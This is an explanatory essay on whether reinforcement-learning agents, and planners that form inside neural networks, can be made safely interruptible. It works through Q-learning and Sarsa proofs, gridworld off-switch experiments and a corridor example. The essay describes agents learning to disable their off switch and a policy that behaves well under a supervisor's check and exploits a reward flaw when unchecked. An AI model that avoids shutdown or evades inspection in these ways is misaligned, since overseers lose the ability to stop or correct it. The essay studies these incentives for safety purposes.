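# Can a learned planner avoid interruptions that its training algorithm ignores?

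## What is an interruption, and what is a learned planner?

A reinforcement learning algorithm is safely interruptible if people can repeatedly stop or redirect a system while it trains, and the system still learns the behaviour that would be best if it were never interrupted again. The proofs that certain algorithms have this property concern the rule that adjusts the system during training. But many systems today are neural networks, and training may produce a process inside the network that plans ahead, with its own predictions of the world and of the people who can stop it. Whether the proofs also apply to such a planner is a separate question.

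### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each available action. Theorists usually model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

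The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time, so an action that pays nothing now may still be the right one. The quantity to maximise is the return, a sum of future rewards in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent does slightly better by reaching it sooner. The survey also interprets the discount as an assumption that the whole interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. The agent cannot avoid such an ending, because no action makes it more or less likely. Interruptions by people, however, usually depend on what the agent is doing.

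The Q-function gives the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following some policy from then on. Its value under optimal behaviour, Q*, satisfies the equation

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

where R is the expected immediate reward and s′ is the next state. In words, an action is worth what it pays at once plus the discounted worth of the best action available afterwards. An agent that knows Q* does not have to think ahead at all. It compares the numbers for the actions in front of it and takes the highest. The algorithm known as Q-learning estimates these numbers from experience: after each step it moves the old estimate some way towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action.

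When a problem is too large for the estimates to fit in a table, a neural network replaces the table. The network is a procedure that turns states into actions, and its behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. A second procedure, the outer update, is the training rule that the designers wrote, and it changes the weights in response to the rewards. Designers can read the outer update line by line and prove theorems about it, but nobody writes the weights by hand. Once training stops, the outer update no longer runs, and the weights alone determine what the agent does in each situation.

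### Interruptions and the warehouse robot

An interruption is an intervention that replaces the agent's chosen action with another one, such as stopping. The chosen action is the one the policy selected, and the executed action is the one that was carried out. The overseer is whoever or whatever is entitled to interrupt, such as a person with a remote control or an automatic monitor that detects when a robot is about to roll off a cliff.

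The standard account of the problem comes from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), which describes a warehouse robot. The robot can stay inside and sort boxes, which has a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, which has a reward of 1 because that job matters more. Walking out of the door has no reward in itself. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors, and it receives a reward of 0 for that trip.

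The designers want the robot to go outside. Suppose, leaving discounting aside, that it keeps a running average of what each job has paid. A dry trip brings in 1 and a wet trip brings in 0, so over many trips the average for outdoor work settles at

½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

while the average for sorting stays at 0.6. A robot that picks the job with the higher average therefore learns to stay indoors. Had nobody ever shut it down, the comparison would have been 1 against 0.6 and it would have gone out every time. The switch comes when shutdowns end more than 40% of the trips; below that, outdoor work still pays better.

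The robot's arithmetic is correct, and we assume the reward function is too. Orseau and Armstrong trace the fault to what counts as part of the task. The designers meant the shutdown as a safeguard from outside the task, but in the robot's experience it is another outdoor event, like meeting a heavy box or a slippery ramp. Staying indoors is a mild case of interruption avoidance, which means acting to make an interruption less likely or less effective. The robot can learn this behavior without any concept of a person or a button.

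The same calculations can also favor more direct forms of avoidance. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for safety problems, includes one in which the agent can step on a button that disables its own interruption. If shutdown means a return of 0, an agent gains by preventing it when it expects positive rewards and by causing it when it expects negative ones. The aim is therefore an agent that neither avoids nor seeks interruptions. In the warehouse example, suppose a lever by the door disables the shutdown, and the time spent pulling it lowers the return by 0.1. A trip with the lever pulled then returns 0.9 in any weather, which is more than the robot gets from either sorting boxes or going out unprotected. A robot that learns from running averages would still have to pull the lever a few times by chance before its averages reflected this.

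Deleting the interrupted trips from the training data works in the warehouse, because the dry trips that remain average 1, but it does not work in general. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives a counterexample in a small MDP. An agent chooses between two actions, *a* and *b*, whose true values are γ/3 and γ/2, so *b* is better. Action *a* can lead to a state in which the overseer always interrupts, and the designers delete every episode in which that happens. The only remaining episodes with *a* are those in which it turned out well, so its estimated value rises to 2γ/3. The agent then switches to *a* and enters the interrupted state more often than before. Whenever overseers interrupt mainly when things are going badly, deleting the interrupted episodes leaves successes overrepresented in the data.

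Orseau and Armstrong instead leave the data unchanged and treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. During the interruption, the agent follows a policy that the overseer has imposed, such as standing still, and the data look as though the agent had chosen to stand still. What the agent learns from these data depends on the algorithm. An on-policy algorithm learns the value of the policy the agent is actually following, including the imposed stops, so it still rates the outdoor trip at 0.5. An off-policy algorithm can learn the value of a different policy, so it can rate the trip at 1, the reward the robot would get if it always carried on with its best action. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, which is off-policy, can ignore interruptions in this way, and that Sarsa, a closely related on-policy algorithm, cannot unless its update is modified.

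### World models and planners

The learners described so far store how good or bad each action is, but not why. A world model is a representation that predicts the probable next state and reward from the current state and an action. A planner uses a world model to compare possible futures before it acts. Some reinforcement learning systems are designed to plan this way. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent first learns from experience how its environment behaves, and then either computes a policy from the model or searches ahead through it. Engineers like this approach because real-world trials are slow and expensive, and a model can replace many of them.

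If the robot by the lever learns from running averages, it has to pull the lever to find out that doing so increases its reward. A planner can calculate the 0.9 without ever having touched the lever, provided its world model predicts that rain leads to a shutdown unless the lever is pulled.

Programmers can write a planner into a system, as they do in model-based reinforcement learning, but a planner can also, at least in principle, arise in a network through training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) describe this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They use the example of TreeQN, a Q-learning agent whose designers built a tree search into the network. The network computes an action's Q-value by looking ahead through an internal model of the environment. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a plain Q-learning network, if it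 is large and flexible enough, might learn to carry out a similar search, because searching ahead is a good way to get the Q-values right. The training algorithm would be ordinary Q-learning in both cases, but in the second nobody would have written the search or know where in the network to find it.

A learned planner is a computation that training produced inside a network and that compares possible futures before acting. Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek *mesa*, "below", because it sits one level below the training algorithm. They stress that the term describes the kind of algorithm the whole network is running, not a second agent hidden inside it. Good results alone don't show that a network is planning. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so, because its designer already did the searching. Similarly, a robot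 that always takes the best route may be planning, or it may be following habits that training selected because they worked.

A planner also needs a standard for ranking the futures it compares. Programmers supply this standard when they write the planner themselves. In a learned planner, training produces the standard, which can be anything that led to high reward in the training environment. This learned objective, called the mesa-objective, may match the reward that the designers specified in all situations or only in those that came up in training. In 2019 this was an argument about what could happen, and Hubinger and colleagues described the conditions under which training finds such planners as very poorly understood. Researchers have since looked for planning inside trained networks.

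### Two intuitive answers

Suppose an outer update provably ignores interruptions, and training with it produces a network containing a learned planner whose world model includes the overseer. The question is whether that planner can avoid interruptions.

One intuitive answer is no, because training that never rewarded avoidance cannot produce it. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit group with which Armstrong was associated, announced the 2016 result, it described the aim as an agent that acts as though it will never experience another interruption. Such an agent has no reason to pull the lever. An off-policy update already assigns the plain outdoor trip a value of 1, so pulling the lever gains nothing and loses 0.1, and a robot that pulled it in training would learn to stop pulling it. The reasoning extends beyond simple learners, since Orseau and Armstrong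 also proved a version of their result for an idealised agent that plans over all computable deterministic environments. They offered it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown.

The other answer is yes, because a planner that understands interruptions can work out how to avoid them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, objected that the method only changes what happens after an actual interruption. If a system foresees an interruption before it has ever undergone one, the training rule has had nothing to correct. His objection concerns systems that pursue particular future outcomes and recognise that they must keep running to reach them. In the warehouse, such a planner would have delivered boxes as its learned objective. Its world model predicts that half of all trips will end in a shutdown, so it rates the plain trip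 at 0.5 and the trip with the lever at 0.9, and it pulls the lever. Hubinger and colleagues argue more generally that safety properties of a training algorithm "may not transfer" to an optimizer that the algorithm produces.

The arithmetic in both answers is correct. The plain trip is worth 1 under the values that the outer update converges to, so using the lever only wastes time. But the planner's own forecast puts the trip's value at 0.5, which makes the lever worth the time it takes. The answers differ on which calculation determines what the robot does. The first answer holds only if training has shaped the planner so thoroughly that its choices match the outer update's values even when it encounters a lever for the first time. The second requires a planner that predicts interruptions and whose learned objective counts them as a loss.

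## What does the off-policy guarantee prove?

The argument that a trained planner would leave the lever alone relies on Orseau and Armstrong's proof that Q-learning can ignore interruptions. How widely their result applies depends on how they defined an interruption and on which term of the Q-learning update excludes interruptions.

### The interruption scheme

Orseau and Armstrong define an interruption using three parts. The initiation function, I, takes the history so far, h, and returns the probability that an interruption should begin now. For example, it might return 1 whenever the overseer presses a button and 0 otherwise. The interruption policy, π_INT, selects the agent's actions during the interruption. The last part, θₜ, is a number between 0 and 1 that scales down the probability at time t, so an interruption takes effect with probability θₜI(h).

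Together these parts turn any policy π into an interruptible one:

INT(π)(a | h) = θₜ I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) · π(a | h)

The left side is the probability that the agent executes action *a* after history h. With I(h) = 1 and θₜ = 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy nine times out of ten and otherwise follows its own base policy π. The agent cannot affect whether an interruption works, because the designers built the override in. The open question is what the base policy learns from a history that contains many overrides.

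θ is the probability that pressing the button works, not a measure of how often people press it. Early in training, pressing it must sometimes do nothing, because an agent that people stop every time it reaches a certain spot can never learn what lies beyond it. Orseau and Armstrong require θ to rise slowly towards 1, so that in the long run the button always works.

### The definition of safe interruptibility

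"Best policy" can mean two things when people interrupt an agent. The optimal policy gets the most reward if no interruptions occur. The int-optimal policy is the base policy that gets the most reward if the interruptions continue. For the warehouse robot, the optimal policy is to go outside and the int-optimal policy is to stay in and sort boxes. Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to learn the optimal policy, even though it will then get less reward whenever the overseer steps in.

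Their definition makes this precise with a thought experiment. Let the agent learn for a long time while people interrupt it, and suppose that at time t the interruptions stop for good. Then compare what the base policy would earn from that moment on with what the optimal policy would earn. The agent is safely interruptible if the difference disappears as t grows:

V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0, where INT(π) generated the history hₜ

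Here V is the expected return from hₜ onwards, under the optimal policy on the left and the base policy on the right. Both start from the history the interrupted agent produced, because in some environments the agent may already have made mistakes that no policy could undo. The strong form of the definition requires the difference to go to zero with probability 1, and the weak form requires this only of its average over time. In both forms, this must hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy, with some sequence of θ that rises to 1. Interruptions may therefore distort what the agent learns, provided that the distortion fades.

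An agent that already follows the optimal policy trivially meets the definition (Theorem 7), since it has nothing left to learn from the interruptions. Designers could therefore train an agent without interruptions, freeze its policy and then add the interruption operator. The rest of the theory addresses the difficult case, in which an agent keeps learning while people interrupt it.

### A two-state counterexample

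The int-optimal policy, by contrast, is not safely interruptible in general (Theorem 8). Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a two-state environment and a discount factor of 0.5. In state s₁, action *b* gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent in s₁, while action *a* gives a reward of 1 and moves it to s₂. In s₂, action *a* also gives a reward of 1, but an interruption forces action *b*, which gives 0. The agent is never interrupted in s₁.

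Without interruptions, an agent that always chooses *a* earns 1 at every step, so its return is

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2

Now suppose interruptions in s₂ take effect with a probability θ of at least 0.5. The agent still collects 1 on the first step. On the second step it is in s₂, where it can expect at most 0.5. Even if every later step pays the full 1, the return is at most

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + (0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75

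An agent that always chooses *b* never enters s₂, so it is never interrupted, and it earns 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. This makes *b* the better choice while the interruptions continue. But if they stop, the agent still earns 1.8 when it could earn 2. This shortfall of 0.2 stays the same however long the agent runs, so it does not vanish in the limit.

The same numbers show how much an agent loses by being safely interruptible. As θ approaches 1, the ceiling falls from 1.75 to 1.5. An agent that ignores interruptions still chooses *a*, so it gets at least 0.3 less than an agent that avoids them.

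### The term that lets interruptions in

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of Q-values and correct one entry after each step. If the agent was in state *s*, executed action *a*, received reward *r* and arrived in state *s′*, the two updates are:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ], where a′ is the action the agent executes next

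The learning rate, α, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target in square brackets. The updates differ only in the last term of the target, which stands for everything that happens after the current step. For this term, Q-learning uses the value of the best available action. Sarsa uses the value of the successor action, the action the agent then executes in *s′*. During an interruption, the overseer's scheme selects that action.

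A single step in the two-state environment shows the effect. Suppose the table already holds the correct values for the uninterrupted task. In s₂, action *a* is worth 2. Action *b* is worth 1, because it gives no reward and the agent can then resume its best policy, which is worth 0.5 × 2. The agent takes *a* in s₁, receives a reward of 1 and arrives in s₂, where an interruption forces *b*. Q-learning's target for *a* in s₁ is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as without the interruption. Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

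If interruptions take effect half the time, Sarsa's targets for *a* average 1.75, and its estimate begins to fall towards that value. The table's value for *b* in s₁ is 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so the agent soon switches to *b*. Once it stays in s₁ for good, its estimate for *b* settles at 1.8, which is still more than *a* can reach. Q-learning also learns from the forced step, but it records only that *b* earns no reward in s₂, which is true whoever selected it.

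Theorem 14 is a convergence result based on this observation. The target in Q-learning doesn't depend on who selects the next action, so the estimates approach the same Q* with or without interruptions, as long as the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. If the agent also explores less over time and, in the limit, always picks the action with the highest value, its base policy becomes optimal, which satisfies the strong form of the definition. Orseau and Armstrong assume bounded rewards, learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, and a finite MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

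For Sarsa, the same kind of analysis leads to a different limit:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ θ I(s′) · Q(s′, a_INT) + (1 − θ I(s′)) · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

where a_INT is an action drawn from the interruption policy. Since θ and I appear in the equation, the values that Sarsa learns depend on when and how often people interrupt. In the two-state environment the result is an agent that always chooses *b*, so Sarsa fails even the weak form of the definition (Theorem 15).

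Safe Sarsa fixes this by changing only the action used in the update. It draws that action from the base policy, which the agent would have followed without the interruption, instead of using the action the agent executes next. In the example, the drawn action is almost always *a*, so the target goes back to 2. The terms with θ and I drop out, so Safe Sarsa converges to the optimal values and satisfies the strong form (Theorem 17). Orseau and Armstrong also proved the weak form for an idealised planning agent (Theorem 18).

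In the proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa, the agent takes the action with the highest value in its table, so a result about the values is also a result about the agent's behaviour.

### A test with neural networks

DeepMind's 2017 paper *AI Safety Gridworlds* tested the prediction on neural networks in its off-switch environment. The agent crosses a small warehouse grid to reach a goal worth 50 points. It loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The only route passes through a corridor cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends. A button off the direct route disables the interruption, and taking the detour to press it gives the highest expected reward.

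The researchers trained two algorithms for a million steps each: A2C, which is on-policy, and Rainbow, a more complex algorithm based on Q-learning. They used 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not, as the theory predicts.

But Rainbow's result depended on two choices in the code. One was to update the value of the action the agent executed, rather than the one it chose. When the agent chose "left" and the interruption turned this into "up", the outcome had to count towards "up". If it had counted towards "left", Rainbow would have learned that walking left from that cell often leads nowhere, as if the interruption were part of the corridor.

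They also switched off n-step returns, a standard part of Rainbow in which the target adds up the rewards from several steps actually taken, then adds an estimate of later rewards. They did this because of a result in another of their environments, where a flask of whisky gives the agent 5 points but makes most of its later moves random. Ordinary Q-learning tends to take the whisky, because it values each state as if the agent could still follow its best policy afterwards. With three-step returns, the agent quickly learned to avoid the flask, which showed that a small change in the target could make a nominally off-policy algorithm sensitive to changes in its own actions.

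### The modified-action MDP

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) introduces a model that covers all of these cases, the modified-action MDP. It is an ordinary MDP with one additional function, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the agent executes action *a* in state *s* when its policy is π. If P_A returns π(a | s), the model reduces to an ordinary MDP. If P_A applies the interruption operator, the model describes interruptions. Other choices of P_A describe worn-out motors or the effects of the whisky.

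P_A may depend on the whole policy, not only on the action chosen in the current state. The model can therefore include an overseer who checks how the agent would behave in other states, or who inspects a neural network's activations before letting it proceed.

In an ordinary MDP, the common ways of stating what an algorithm should achieve all lead to an optimal policy. Langlois and Everitt distinguish four objectives and show that these can lead to different policies when something modifies the agent's actions.

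Reward maximisation means finding the policy with the highest expected return, without any assumptions about where the reward comes from. Evolution strategies do this by trying out many variants of a policy and moving towards those that score well. Since the score comes from the executed actions, any behaviour that stops an interruption from working raises the score.

Bellman optimality is the objective behind Q-learning. Its equations don't include P_A, so the solution is the optimal policy for the same environment without modifications. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to this policy if the agent keeps visiting every combination of state and action. Their result extends the 2016 result from interruptions to any modification of the agent's actions.

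The third and fourth objectives come from a single equation, which values an action by assuming that the agent follows its current policy afterward. When actions can be modified, this assumption can mean two things. The virtual policy value uses a next action drawn from the policy, while the empirical policy value uses the next action the agent executes. The matching algorithms are Virtual Sarsa, which has the same update as Safe Sarsa, and Empirical Sarsa, which is ordinary Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa ignores modifications. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future modifications but not for a modification of the current action, and in some environments its equations have no solution.

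Langlois and Everitt describe the consequences in terms of two incentives. An algorithm has an adversarial state incentive if it favours policies that lead to states where the overseer has less control, for instance by disabling an off switch. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it favours policies that avoid triggering the intervention, for instance by looking harmless under inspection. Reward maximisation creates both incentives, and the empirical policy value creates only the adversarial state incentive. Bellman optimality and the virtual policy value create neither.

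This analysis corrects the usual explanation, in which the gridworld researchers attributed the difference between their agents to off-policy and on-policy learning. Virtual Sarsa draws its successor action from the current policy, as on-policy algorithms do, but still ignores interruptions. Whether an algorithm ignores them depends on whether the overseer may have imposed the successor action in its target. The disagreement is partly about words, because Virtual Sarsa is not on-policy if "the policy being followed" means the executed one. Still, the successor action is the better test. It also accounts for the three-step returns, which bring executed actions into the target of an algorithm that people call off-policy.

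### What the four algorithms did

Langlois and Everitt designed an environment, Simulation-Oversight, in which the four objectives should lead to visibly different behaviour. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. In the simulation, completing the task honestly gives a reward of 0 and exploiting the flaw gives 1. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3 respectively. Aborting always gives −3.

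Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort. The supervisor never checks what the agent would do in reality.

The researchers trained each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps, and every run of a given algorithm ended with the same policy. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere. The supervisor caught them almost every time, and their average reward was close to −3. They kept trying because random exploration occasionally gets an agent past the check, which is enough for the table to record that the exploit yields a reward of 3 in reality. Early in training, both behaved as the supervisor wanted and earned close to 2, but only because of how the code broke ties between equal values, and they stopped behaving this way as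 they learned more.

Empirical Sarsa also learned to exploit the flaw everywhere, but its value estimates for reality included the forced aborts, so it chose the simulation, where nobody intervenes. The evolution strategy needed orders of magnitude more training data and found the policy with the highest reward. That policy chose reality and exploited the flaw there, but did the task as intended in the simulation, so the supervisor did not intervene.

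Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well while someone is checking and badly when the stakes are higher. The evolution strategy does not model a supervisor. It kept this combination of behaviours because policies with it scored better. They argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their poor scores, because their failed attempts make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

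They also ran the four algorithms on slightly simplified versions of the off-switch and whisky environments:

| Algorithm | Successor action in the update | Simulation-Oversight | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The highest-valued one | Chooses reality, exploits everywhere | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Drawn from the chosen policy | Chooses reality, exploits everywhere | No | Yes |
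| Empirical Sarsa | The executed one | Chooses the simulation, exploits everywhere | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | None; it scores whole policies | Chooses reality, exploits only there | Yes | No |

For the off switch, the paper's main text reports 15 runs of 100 million steps per algorithm, but its appendix reports 10 runs of 10 million. Virtual Sarsa's result is the least certain, because its average probability of disabling the switch rose at the end of training and individual runs switched between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt think the cause was a fixed learning rate, which they used because the theoretically correct one made learning too slow.

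The last two columns of the table show opposite results. An algorithm that ignores changes to its own actions leaves the off switch alone, but for the same reason it does not learn that the whisky will ruin its performance. To get the right behaviour in both cases, designers must decide which changes to treat as modified actions and which as part of the environment. Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky if its update credited the action that the agent chose while drunk instead of the random one it executed.

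These 2021 results come from a three-state environment and grids of a few cells, with values and policies stored in tables. They confirm that the algorithms behave as the equations predict, but they are not evidence about large networks. They also leave out much of modern practice. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether algorithms that search directly for a good policy could easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt found that REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more probable when high returns follow them, behaves differently from their four algorithms, and they left a precise account of its behavior to future work.

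### Interruptions that reach the reward or the critic

All of these results concern interruptions that replace an action without changing the reward function. Some robotics methods instead put the interruption into the reward. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) consider robots whose true reward function nobody has written down and whose only feedback comes from a person with an emergency stop. Their method gives each step a reward of −1 if the person pressed the stop and 0 otherwise, and trains with an off-policy algorithm related to Q-learning.

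An off-policy learner trained in this way learns to avoid interventions, and Theorem 14 does not rule this out. The theorem guarantees convergence to the best policy for the reward function in use, and here that policy gives the person no reason to press the stop. This can be what the designers want, if people stop only bad behaviour. But a learner can avoid the stop without doing the task. Pronovost and colleagues describe a simulated lander whose supervisor intervenes when it descends too fast near the ground. RLIF, an earlier method that only minimises interventions, learned to stay away from the ground altogether. Their own method, which also keeps the lander close to a policy learned beforehand, learned to land.

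Interruptions can affect training less visibly in actor-critic algorithms, which train one network to select actions and another, the critic, to estimate future returns. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, use both the 2016 interruption scheme and the modified-action MDP to describe drones whose collision-avoidance system or remote pilot sometimes takes over. They train with PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm. They exclude takeover steps from the part of the actor's update that rewards good actions, because the drone never executed the actor's proposed actions and their results are unknown.

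The critic, however, still learns from the executed flight, including takeovers. Its estimates help judge the drone's actions before a takeover, so the consequences of interruptions still affect how the actor is trained. By the successor-action test, such an update does not ignore interruptions. The drones could not exploit this in training, because takeovers came at random times that did not depend on the drones' actions. Conrad and colleagues were also studying a different question, how well a drone flies once it regains control. Their best design reduced collisions after takeovers by 74% compared with a standard network with memory.

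### Groups of learners

The 2016 definition compares an agent with the optimal policy. When several agents learn together, the best action for each depends on what the others do, so there may be no single optimal policy. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) proposed a definition that applies to each step of learning instead of the end result.

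The motivating example has two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Both cars earn rewards for speed and a penalty for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car can therefore earn more by tailgating, despite the penalty. Once it has learned this, Adam cannot brake safely even when there is snow on the road. Bob's car learned to tailgate from the interruptions of Adam's car, without ever being interrupted itself. This could happen even if each car used an algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own.

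The new property, dynamic safe interruptibility, has two conditions. The agents must continue to explore every state and action while θ rises to 1, and the interruption probability must make no difference to any single update:

P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, s, a, θ) = P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, s, a)

This condition means that once the current Q-values, the state and the action are known, θ adds no information about the next Q-values. A single Q-learning agent meets it because the reward and the next state depend only on the state and the executed action. Sarsa does not, because its update also uses the next executed action, which depends on θ.

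The condition on each update does not determine which behaviour the agents finally learn. Interruptions can still make some situations come up more often, and El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that this may lead a group of agents to settle into one stable pattern of behaviour rather than another when several are possible.

Whether a group passes depends on what its members can observe. If every agent sees the actions of all the others and learns values for the combinations, Q-learning still has the property. Independent learners, which keep values only for their own actions, do not. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which agents A and B each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. Interruptions force A to play 0 and B to play 1. Suppose that B currently prefers 1, and picks an action at random with probability ε in order to explore. When A plays 0, it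 earns a reward only if B escapes interruption, explores, and happens to pick 0:

P(reward) = (1 − θ) × ε × ½

With ε = 0.2, this probability is 10% when there are no interruptions and 1% when θ is 0.9. A observes only its own action and the reward, so its estimate of the value of playing 0 falls as B is interrupted more often. A uses ordinary Q-learning, which would ignore interruptions of A if A were the only agent, but interruptions of B appear to A as a change in the environment.

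El Mhamdi and colleagues show that independent learners regain the property if each one receives a signal whenever any learner is interrupted and discards that step. Discarding single steps avoids the bias that comes from deleting whole episodes, because whether an interruption takes effect in a step depends on the current state and not on the step's outcome. The remaining steps are therefore a fair sample. In the two-car example, Bob's car would have to receive a signal every time Adam takes the wheel.

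## Does the guarantee bind a planner that forms inside the network?

In the convergence proofs, the agent looks up Q-values in a table and takes the action with the highest value. A neural network computes Q-values rather than looking them up, and the computation may include a planner that predicts when the overseer will interrupt. The guarantee still applies to such a planner if training makes the network's outputs equal Q* in every state, because the agent's choice of action depends only on those outputs.

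### From function to mechanism

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, so a network that searches ahead can be an optimizer while one that retrieves stored answers is not, even if both give the same output for every input. If one of these networks leaves the off switch alone, the other does too.

The convergence theorems are about the network's outputs, which are its Q-values. If these equal Q* for every state and action, an agent that picks the highest-valued action acts optimally for the uninterrupted task, whether the values come from a table, a few layers of arithmetic or a search through possible futures. A planner inside the network may predict interruptions accurately, but if that prediction changed the Q-values, they would no longer equal Q*.

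The argument does not depend on what the planner is trying to achieve. It rules out any combination of world model and learned objective that would lead to a non-optimal choice, but leaves open how the network avoids such a choice. The planner's world model might omit interruptions, or include them while the learned objective gives them no weight. Or another part of the network might correct the planner's ranking before it reaches the output.

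The theorems prove that the values converge to Q* when they are stored in a table. Convergence is only an assumption for networks, and a trained network's values will at best be close to Q*. How close they need to be depends on the situation.

### A corridor with a stop button

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal worth 50 points. It loses 1 point per step, and the episode lasts at most 20 steps. The direct route takes 6 steps. Three steps along it, the robot passes an overseer who, half the time, presses a stop button that holds the robot still until the episode ends. A detour of 8 steps passes a switch that disables the stop button. There is no discounting, and the state includes the number of steps taken so far, so that the problem is an MDP.

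| Route | Value under Q* | Forecast that includes interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 6 steps | 50 − 6 = 44 | ½ × 44 + ½ × (−20) = 12 |
| Detour, 8 steps | 50 − 8 = 42 | 42 |

Under Q*, the direct route is better by 2 points because the detour takes two extra steps. For a planner that forecasts what will really happen, the detour is better by 30 points. Being held lowers the return by 64 points, from 44 to −20, and it happens half the time, so the detour avoids an average loss of 32 points and loses only 2 to the extra steps.

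Now suppose that a network's Q-values come from this realistic forecast, and that designers train it with one-step Q-learning. When the robot reaches the overseer, it is 3 steps from the goal and 17 steps from the end of the episode. The forecast for stepping forward is therefore

½ × 47 + ½ × (−17) = 15

When the overseer presses the button, the robot stands still, so the update changes only the value of standing still. The value of stepping forward changes only when the robot gets past. It then loses 1 point and arrives 2 steps from the goal, where the value is 48, so the target is 47. The network's estimate of 15 is 32 too low, and the error recurs on every trip that gets through. As the outer update corrects it, the targets for earlier steps rise too, and the value of the direct route at the start climbs from 12 to 44.

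Training thus pushes against any effect the forecast has on the Q-values, but it does not necessarily erase the forecast. The weights that predict the overseer's behaviour can survive if they stop influencing the outputs, or if the network also uses them to predict something that matters for reward.

### A network that searches a tree

TreeQN, the Q-learning agent with a built-in search, shows how this could work in a real network. As Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017) describe in *TreeQN and ATreeC*, an encoder first turns the agent's observation into a list of numbers, *z*. For each action, a learned transition function predicts the next such list, and a learned reward function predicts the immediate reward. The network repeats this for every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth, estimates the value of the states it has predicted, and works back to the first action. In its simplest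 form, a search two steps deep computes

Q(z, a) = r(z, a) + γ max over b of [ r(z_a, b) + γ V(z_ab) ]

where z_a is the predicted state after action *a*, z_ab is the predicted state after *a* and then *b*, and V is the learned estimate of what follows. The version that Farquhar and colleagues trained replaced the maximum with a weighted average, so that training would adjust every branch and not just the best one.

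TreeQN is not a learned planner in the full sense, because its designers wrote the search, but its world model is learned. The outer update compares the final Q-value with its target and passes the error back through the tree. This trains the transition function to produce good Q-values, whether or not its predictions match what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues describe the model as "only weakly grounded" in the environment. They found no benefit from penalizing errors in predicted states, although penalizing errors in predicted rewards did help.

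The search still improved performance. In a box-pushing game, agents that searched two or three steps ahead learned faster and scored higher than agents that searched one step ahead. On nine Atari games, the differences between depths were less clear. Farquhar and colleagues inspected the trees and found that the agents often did not go on to follow the highest-scoring branch. The tree refined the estimates for the next action, but it did not reliably predict what the agent would do later.

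If such a tree is choosing a route through the corridor and predicts that stepping forward leads to being held, the resulting Q-value is too low. The error changes the transition function, reward function and value estimates until the tree returns 44 and 42. A network can therefore search ahead before every action and still ignore interruptions, but we can't tell from this behavior what its internal states represent.

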